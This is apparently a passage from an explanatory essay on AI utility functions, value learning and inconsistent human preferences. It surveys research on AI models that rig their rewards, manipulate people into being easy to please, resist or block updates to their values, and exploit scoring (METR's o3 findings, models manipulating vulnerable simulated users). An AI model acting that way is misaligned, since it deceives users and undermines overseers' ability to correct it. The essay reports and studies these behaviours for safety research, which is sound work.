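| Alters people | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Helps honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The AI helps people if present people are the judges, but alters them if future people are, because future people would rate being altered 1.0 and being helped only 0.7. The number of people doesn't affect either choice, because the ratings are averaged. The average rating for altering everyone is 1.0 whether there is one person or eight billion.

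A large population can still make it harder to alter enough people. If the AI alters a share x of the population and helps the rest honestly, the average rating by future people is 0.7 + 0.3x. To raise the average by 0.1, the AI has to alter a third of the population. That is one person in a group of three, but about 2.7 billion people in a population of eight billion. If each alteration required surgery, honest help would probably be a better use of the AI's time.

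If one message can reach everyone, a larger population makes manipulation more attractive, because the message takes the same effort to write however many people read it. Suppose that a message wins over 1% of its readers, that each person it wins over adds 0.3 points to the sum of everyone's ratings, and that the effort of writing it could otherwise have added 1,000 points. In a population of 10,000, the message adds 100 × 0.3 = 30 points, so it isn't worth writing. In a population of eight billion, it adds 80 million × 0.3 = 24 million points.

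### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard's remedy is to evaluate each possible future using models of people as they are now. If the AI altered people in the future, that would change the future being evaluated, but the evaluation would still use the values of present people.

Hibbard also fixes the list of judges at the moment the AI starts to act. Otherwise, the AI could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. If eight billion people rate a future 0.7, and the AI adds eight billion who rate it 1.0, the average rises to 0.85 although nobody in the original population is better off.

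The remedy works only if present people can recognize the alteration. The rating of 0.1 in the example depends on their realizing that drugs or manipulation produced the contentment they see. They might miss a shift in opinion that took decades, because they explore only a short period of the future. In Hibbard's book, the acting AI supplies the software that generates these previews. This is harmless if the software is a fixed part of the design, but if the AI could choose how to present each future, it could raise its score with flattering previews, without altering any real person.

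Fixed values also go out of date. People born after the AI starts have no say, and the AI keeps acting on the old values of people who change their minds. Hibbard therefore suggests that the AI periodically relearn people's values, and that the people already counted as human decide by consensus whom to count at each update. He warns that letting the utility function evolve could also be risky.

### Why updating brings the incentive back

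Judging outcomes by people's present values removes the AI's incentive to make people easy to please, but if the AI must later relearn those values, it gains an incentive to stop them from changing. Suppose the AI will relearn people's values next year and expects them to have changed. The plan it follows after the update will score 0.4 by present values, compared with 0.7 for the plan it would follow without the update. The AI judges both plans by present values, so it has a reason to block the update. It could disable the part of its program that relearns values, or it could discourage people from changing their minds so that the update produces the same values as before.

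In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studied the general problem that an AI's current values influence how it acquires later ones, which he calls motivated value selection. His main example comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks that baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

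| How the AI evaluates its options | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have when it acts | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, if it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

An AI that doesn't ask causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 because it is only half convinced that death is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths. Under its present values, these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. This mistake is easy to correct by having the AI evaluate its later actions using the values it will have when it takes them. One cake is then worth 1 and three deaths are worth 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

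The correction fails if the AI can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, so it causes three deaths without asking. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead sacrifice some utility to get the answer "cake". Armstrong points out that a clever AI could influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or asking leading questions.

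His solution is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this rule, the AI's actions can't, on average, change how likely it thinks each set of values is to be right. If the AI knew the answer would be "cake", it would already have to believe that cake was right. It could still learn from answers it couldn't predict.

A simple version of the rule has a loophole. Suppose the AI can produce three of one option, cake or death, but only one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier to produce, but it will find out before it acts. Someone is ready to tell it that the harder option is the right one. Hearing this leaves cake and death equally likely on average, so the AI obeys the rule, but it also cuts the AI's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the AI avoids the conversation. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the rule to hold given any fact about the world. He didn't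 know how to build an AI that satisfied this stronger rule, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

He therefore proposed a more direct method, which compensates the AI for a change of values. When it switches from utility function u to utility function v, its score becomes

v − (the v it expects after switching) + (the u it would have expected without switching).

If the agent expects to score 0.9 under v and would have expected 0.7 under u, its expected score after switching is 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.7. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch, hastening it or steering it towards different values.

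This AI is indifferent to the update, so it has no reason to protect the update either. Armstrong notes that it might let the updating mechanism decay or build other AIs that lack one. It would also sacrifice anything it will value after the update for a tiny gain under its present values. Indifference removes the AI's motive to manipulate people's future values, but the AI could still damage those values as a side effect of its other actions.

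Hibbard describes the problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. In his design, updating the utility function is part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't decide each time whether to update. But he recognizes that the agent might take some other action to remove the updates from its program. One partial answer is to let the learning agent study people for longer before the acting agent starts, so that the first utility function is more accurate. That reduces errors about what people want now, but it can't account for how they will change. Hibbard also proposes agents that model themselves, and argues that they can avoid the inconsistency. However, he acknowledges in his book that it is hard to prove that an AI will behave ethically, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

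### Learning from ratings without rigging them

Everitt and Hutter wanted an AI that could keep learning from people's ratings without any incentive to rig them. In their method, value reinforcement learning, the AI treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It has one set of beliefs about which rewards it will observe, and another about which utility functions are likely to be right. It may take an action only if the two agree, so that for every state s that the action might lead to, and every reward r,

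B(r | s) = C(r | s).

B is the probability of observing reward r in state s, and C is the probability that the true utility of s is r. If the AI rigs its sensor to always show 1, it will be certain of observing 1 but not certain that the state is worth 1. B and C then differ, so the rule forbids the action, and the designers don't have to list every form of tampering in advance.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that isn't sure what its owner wants. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the idea that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the idea that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the rule, the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1. It would then take the reading as proof that its owner wanted it to lose, so it expects a utility of 1. With the rule, it can't rig the sensor in this way, and losing has an expected utility of

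2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is worse than 0. They prove that an AI restricted by the rule always evaluates the results of its actions by its current beliefs about the true utility function, so it gains nothing by shifting the evidence.

They also tested the method in a simulation with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always rigged its reward to 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the new agent to states where its rewards were genuine.

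The proof covers an AI that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the AI's two sets of beliefs agree whenever nothing has tampered with the reward. Designers can achieve this by identifying some states where they know the reward is genuine.

The person giving the rewards has a fixed utility function, which is a more serious limitation for an AI that might alter people. A designer could treat any change in that person as tampering and forbid the AI from causing it. But this rule would also forbid the AI from telling her something that gave her a good reason to change her mind, because her new ratings would no longer match her old values. Hibbard's reliance on present people has much the same drawback.

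### Counting present and future values together

Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, describes an AI that maximizes an average of its present and future utility functions, an idea he takes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Suppose the AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can make 500 more, for a total of 1,000, or it can let people change its goal to making staples, which it will value at 10 each, and make 500 of those. The second result is worth 500 under its present utility function and 5,000 under its future one. The average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the AI accepts the change.

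The same calculation gives the AI a reason to manipulate people into giving it a more generous utility function. Averaging over time would only partly protect people from being altered. In the earlier example, altering people would score (0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.55, below the 0.7 for honest help. But if present people rated the altered future at 0.5, perhaps because the change was subtle, altering them would score (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75 and the AI would do it.

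Goldstein suggests two penalties. One gives a future utility function less weight the more generous it is. The AI is indifferent between paperclips and staples if its present utility function has a weight w such that

500w + 5,000(1 − w) = 1,000,

which gives w = 8/9. If each staple were worth 100, w would have to be 98/99. As with Armstrong's method, an AI that is exactly indifferent has no reason to protect people's ability to change its goals.

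Under the other penalty, the AI ignores future utility functions when it evaluates an action that takes a lot of effort. Goldstein suggests measuring effort by the amount of computation. Accepting people's offer to change its goal takes the AI little effort, while manipulating them into making the offer usually takes more. Goldstein admits that an AI could still manipulate people constantly in low-effort ways, and he calls his ideas for measuring effort sketchy. The penalty also seems weakest against mass persuasion, since an AI may need very little computation to write a message that reaches millions of people.

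In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the wider problem of preferences that an AI can influence. In their model, what a person wants depends on her state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state. They compared eight definitions of what it means for an AI to serve such a person. One judges the AI's actions by her initial preferences, and another by her final ones. Every definition either encouraged some undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. If so, designers will have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and people's preferences can't settle that question because the AI can change them.

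### What trained models have done

The agents in these theories maximize their reward or utility by definition. Training rewards today's models for high scores, but this doesn't show that they have reward itself as their goal. Experiments and tests reported in 2025 show only that some models exploit the way people or programs score them.

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of research-engineering tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research-engineering tasks. Exploiting the scoring fits the broad definition of wireheading, because the model raised its measured score without doing the work. But o3 interfered with the task's scoring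 rather than its own view of the world. It was also being tested rather than trained, so the score brought it no further reward. A habit learned in training would explain its behaviour at least as well as a desire for reward.

Other studies examine behavior closer to corrupting the reward generator. In 2025 research, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. The other 98% didn't protect the vulnerable users, because a model that can tell users apart can get higher ratings from a few without lowering its ratings from the rest. The users were simulated by language models, so although the study shows that this kind of training can lead to manipulation, it doesn't measure how often that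 happens with people.

Experiments show that a model can shift people's judgment while getting better ratings from them. In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on advice about personal conflicts. People who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. The experiments didn't train a model on these ratings, and flattery is much milder than the alterations in Hibbard's example. But developers who trained on such ratings would be rewarding the model for distorting its users' judgment.

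## Does inconsistency in human values make a utility function the wrong objective?

Some critics argue that because people are inconsistent, an AI shouldn't have a utility function at all. They base this on three claims: that people have no utility function, that none can therefore serve as an AI's objective, and that a designer who chooses one makes decisions people never made. One can accept some of these claims and reject the others.

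### Gaps that numbers can't represent

People have no utility function that fits all their preferences exactly. Cycles in their preferences would be enough to rule one out, but real cycles seem to be fairly rare. Gaps in their preferences also rule one out and are probably more common.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how to tell a gap in preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar, she wasn't indifferent. No utility function fits her answers, because the egg and the album would need equal utilities, and the egg plus a dollar would then have to score higher than the album.

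Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more serious example in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps, and concludes that a utility function can only approximate a person's preferences. Many decision theorists don't consider gaps irrational. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who argued that rationality doesn't require completeness.

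A utility function that only approximates human values may still be good enough for an AI. Hibbard accepted an approximation because something has to fill the gaps, and Armstrong because he expected every reasonable version to avoid disasters. These arguments work well when the approximation only affects close calls, but less well when it has to override a principle that people hold firmly.

### When firm principles form a cycle

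Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes such cases from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several sets of attractive principles contradict one another. The simplest proof compares four possible worlds. With invented numbers, where any welfare above 0 means a life worth living, they might be:

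| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| W1 | 1 million people with welfare 90 |
| W2 | 1 million people with welfare 91 and 999 million with welfare 1 |
| W3 | 1 billion people with welfare 2 |
| W4 | 1 billion people with welfare 3 |

W2 seems no worse than W1, because the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. W3 seems at least as good as W2, because it is equal and nearly everyone gains. W4 is better than W3, because everyone is better off. But many people also think that a flourishing population like W1 is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which makes W1 at least as good as W4. The four judgments form a loop:

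W4 ≻ W3 ≽ W2 ≽ W1 ≽ W4.

Any utility function must break at least one of these four principles. Adding up welfare ranks W4 above W1, and averaging it ranks W1 above W2. Learning from human feedback doesn't help, because supervisors who hold all four principles will give the AI comparisons that form the same loop.

Eckersley recommends building uncertainty into the objective, and describes two ways to do it. The AI can leave at least two comparisons open. One isn't enough, because if the AI accepts W4 ≻ W3 ≽ W2 ≽ W1, transitivity puts W4 above W1. Alternatively, the AI can assign a probability to each complete ranking. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' chances of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be 25% or more. For a loop of n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

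The theorem is a problem for any complete ranking, whether an AI, a health service or a philosopher makes it. It doesn't show that leaving a question open is better than answering it. An AI that leaves W1 and W4 unranked avoids contradicting a principle, but it doesn't follow the principle either. Eckersley prefers uncertainty for a political reason. He thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to decide which principle to give up when people disagree about it.

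Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives usually won't. He proves neither claim. An uncertain AI can still have a utility function, because if it assigns probabilities to several utility functions and averages them, the result is another utility function. Eckersley suggests a rule that doesn't average, in which the AI takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person.

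### Must an inconsistent agent lose money?

The main argument that a rational agent needs a utility function is that any agent without one can be led into a sure loss. The stamp collector with cyclic preferences could protect herself by remembering earlier trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a money pump that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance.

His book opens with an academic choosing between three contracts in 1955. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because it pays much more. She already has A. Suppose the dean announces three offers:

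1. Pay $20 to keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, take B, and hear no more offers.
3. If she refuses again, take C or keep A.

She knows that she would take C at the third offer. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays the $20. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer. Gustafsson extends the method so that she pays more than a million dollars.

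She could escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, even though she would rather have C when the third offer comes. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats such resolve as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes practical ways to compute plans that avoid money pumps. Gustafsson rejects this escape because he thinks a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. A designer could still build an AI that keeps to its plans, but its behaviour would then depend on how it chose the plan, and its cyclic preferences don't determine which plan is best. So designers have good reason to repair cycles before an AI acts on them.

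Gaps are much less dangerous. Suppose an agent has the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album, then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but its preferences never require it to accept. Thornley proposes removing this risk with a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent can't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. He proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses to them.

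Gustafsson would call the lost egg a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect the second trade. If the second trade is acceptable, the first must be the mistake, and he bases his argument for completeness on that conclusion. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may consider options it has already given up. Thornley doesn't need to settle it, because he is asking whether advanced AIs will have complete preferences. If following his rule protects an AI from losses, the AI has little reason to complete its preferences in order to avoid them.

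Thornley checked the "coherence theorems" often cited in writing on AI safety and found that they don't prove that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. Writers have used that claim to argue that capable AIs will become maximizers. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they restrict an agent's beliefs about probability, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that maximizing expected utility is the way to avoid certain inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

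Some readers dismissed this as a dispute over terminology. A more substantive objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule will act more and more as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turns down restricts its later choices. That seems right, but the utility function that eventually describes its behavior would then depend on the order of the offers it received, so designers would have no reason to think the function reflects anyone's values.

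### Making several utility functions agree

A designer can represent a person's gaps with a set of utility functions instead of one. If X and Y are lotteries, X counts as better than Y only when

E[u(X)] > E[u(Y)] for every function u in the set,

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X. If the functions disagree, the AI leaves the pair unranked.

Suppose a patient can't decide how to weigh a long life against a comfortable one. The set contains one function for each, with these invented scores:

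| Treatment | Length of life | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 2 |
| Palliative care | 2 | 10 |
| Drug now | 5 | 5 |
| Drug later | 4 | 4 |

Taking the drug now beats taking it later on both functions, and no other pair is ranked. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two rules for choosing among such options. The more permissive rule keeps every option that no other option beats on all the functions, which leaves surgery, palliative care and the drug now. The stricter rule keeps only options that come first on at least one function, so it leaves surgery and palliative care but discards the drug now, the compromise that many patients might want.

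Tossing a coin between surgery and palliative care has an expected score of 6 on both functions, so it beats taking the drug now. The AI would recommend the coin toss, although the patient prefers neither of its possible results to the drug. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom if they are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The paper keeps the principle, rejects independence, and calls for a new decision theory. A designer who wants to respect gaps in people's preferences can't simply apply the usual mathematics of expected utility to each function.

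Both of Benavoli and colleagues' rules can leave several options on the list, so the AI needs another way to choose between them. It could follow the economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule, described in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), and keep a default option unless another option is preferred to it. If a patient was due to take the drug later, the AI would give it now but make no further change. A patient already booked for surgery would have surgery. In many cases the outcome therefore depends on the default, which someone has to choose. A shortsighted version of the rule also misses gains. An agent with the egg would refuse to swap it for the album, even if it could then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar.

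Eckersley lists other possibilities, including asking a person, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option and treating the remaining options as equal. He considers none of them ideal. Asking works only if someone is available and has an answer. An agent that chooses at random over a series of trades can lose money unless it also follows something like Thornley's rule. Treating the options as equal restores the utility function, because adding a single dollar to either the egg or the album would then make it the better option.

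### Acting only where people agree

The same method can combine different people's preferences. Under the intersection rule, the AI ranks X above Y only if everyone does. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when preferences may be incomplete, so the rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. However, the rule gives everyone a veto. The paper also reports a 2009 result by Pini and colleagues that a dictator is again unavoidable if every preference order, including the group's, must have a best or a worst option. Having a best option for the group would help an AI that has to act, so this result limits how useful the escape from Arrow's theorem is.

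Requiring unanimity often leaves hard choices unresolved. The 100 raters whose votes on three answers formed a cycle don't all agree on any pair, and people wouldn't all agree about extinction if 3% thought it was best. An AI that keeps to a default unless everyone prefers a change wouldn't cause extinction, because the other 97% could veto it. But if the default were to let a deadly epidemic spread, the 3% could veto the cure. The rule's safety therefore depends on what happens when the AI does nothing.

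A designer could lower the threshold and let the AI act when 90% of people agree. If each person has a consistent ranking, this rules out cycles with fewer than ten options. Each person must disagree with at least one step of any cycle, so the average support for the steps in an n-step cycle can't exceed (n − 1)/n, which reaches 90% only when n is at least ten. Cycles that long are possible with thousands of possible policies, though they would need an unusual pattern of disagreement.

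### Decisions that nobody made

A utility function has to rank the egg and the album, even though people never did. A default or a coin toss also determines what happens when people can't choose. But with these alternatives, designers can see which choices people's preferences don't settle, and can decide openly what the AI should do in those cases.

Most preference data doesn't record this information, because annotators have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show what happens when someone with two utility functions has to choose between options she can't compare. They assume that she weights the functions by w and 1 − w, and that w varies a little from one choice to the next around an average of t, with standard deviation τ. If option x beats option y by d₁ on the first function and d₂ on the second, then

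P(x over y) ≈ Φ([t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / [τ |d₁ − d₂|]),

where Φ(k) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than k standard deviations above its average.

Suppose job x beats job y by 3 on income but loses by 2 on family time, so d₁ = 3 and d₂ = −2. If t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of Φ(1), or about 84%, that she chooses x. She makes no mistakes in these choices, and when one job is better on both counts she always picks it. But an AI that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she gets this comparison wrong 16% of the time.

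This misreading can affect whether the AI accepts supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person approve or block its action. If the robot is certain about the person's utility function and expects the person to make errors, it never gains by letting them decide. In 1,000 simulations, robots that relied on a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. So forcing people to choose can make an overconfident AI less likely to defer to them.

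The proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options. If a person makes no errors, then neither acting nor doing nothing can score higher than deferring to her on every one of her utility functions. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because deferring may not score higher than the other actions on every one either. The robot is then undecided, and in the model it takes no action. The remedy is still easy to try, since it only requires adding a button to the annotators' screen.

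In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit (2023) finds the same difficulty inside one person. He models her as several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns their wishes into actions. An AI could serve the result of that process, which is roughly what she asks for, but then it might respond to a request for help being more productive by making her stop caring about her friends. Or it could serve the parts and bargain between them better than she does. In that case, if she asks for a holiday with her partner, it might conclude that she secretly wants to leave him and book somewhere horrible to start a fight.

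Requiring every part to agree would prevent both outcomes, but it would stop the AI from helping a smoker to quit if one part of her wanted a cigarette. Kulveit thinks existing proposals give unsatisfactory answers or are too vague to use in training. He warns designers not to leave the problem to a future AI, because today's systems already resolve people's inner conflicts in ways nobody has chosen.

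### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the AI's objective. They want an AI to follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. When she has to choose between options she can't compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to help her harm others.

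They argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves. On this view, a majority vote has less authority. If most annotators don't notice a kind of insult, their votes are poor evidence about whether it is harmful, and the people it targets may be better judges. Similarly, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably have a veto.

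Following norms still requires weighing values against each other. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever someone asks for dangerous information, and people disagree about norms just as they disagree about outcomes. However, deciding how an assistant should behave raises fewer such conflicts than deciding the future of humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions for limited tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort.

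An assistant that tries to maximize its total score across many tasks also has a motive to steer people toward easier requests. If easy requests earn 0.9 and hard ones 0.5, it gains 0.4 every time it talks someone into asking for something easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt a solution from Thornley's work on AIs that accept being switched off. The assistant ranks outcomes only within a fixed sequence of requests. Between outcomes that follow different sequences it has a "preference gap", which means it prefers neither. It still tries to do each task well but has no motive to steer people, though the gap gives it no reason to avoid steering them by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to build such gaps into an AI at scale.

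This use of gaps doesn't depend on human inconsistency. Even if everyone had a perfect utility function, a designer might not want an AI to maximize it, because many utility functions give a capable AI reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that large models had fairly coherent preferences despite being trained on inconsistent human data. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and fitted a random utility model to the answers. Larger models' choices were more decisive and more transitive, and a single set of utilities predicted them better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. This low rate is compatible with the many cycles that Hu and colleagues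 found in GPT-4o's judgments, because each set of ten answers contains 120 triples.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose those ratios, and few annotators would defend them. If the ratios are real, they clearly show that a consistent objective can contain decisions that people never made.

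The values that models appear to express in forced choices may not be real. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences changed with small changes in how a question was presented. They also repeated the comparison of lives with a neutral answer available, and GPT-4o usually chose it. In a forced choice, a model that treats two lives as equal, or has no view, still has to name one of them, so a small tendency in its answers can look like a value. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same problem in people.

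The criticism weakens the claim about exchange rates more than the claim about coherence. Small tendencies can be very consistent, and a model could have a stable ranking of outcomes without acting on it. Both studies examined models now more than a year old, and both relied mainly on the models' answers to questions. A stronger test would check whether the same utilities predict what a model does during long tasks when it hasn't been asked to compare anything.

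Coherence in a trained model is weak evidence about the people who supplied the data, because training on a reward model's scores favours a consistent ranking even if the raters' preferences contained cycles and gaps. A developer who finds that a model's choices fit a utility function still has to find out which of the raters' judgments training preserved, which it overrode, and what preferences it added.
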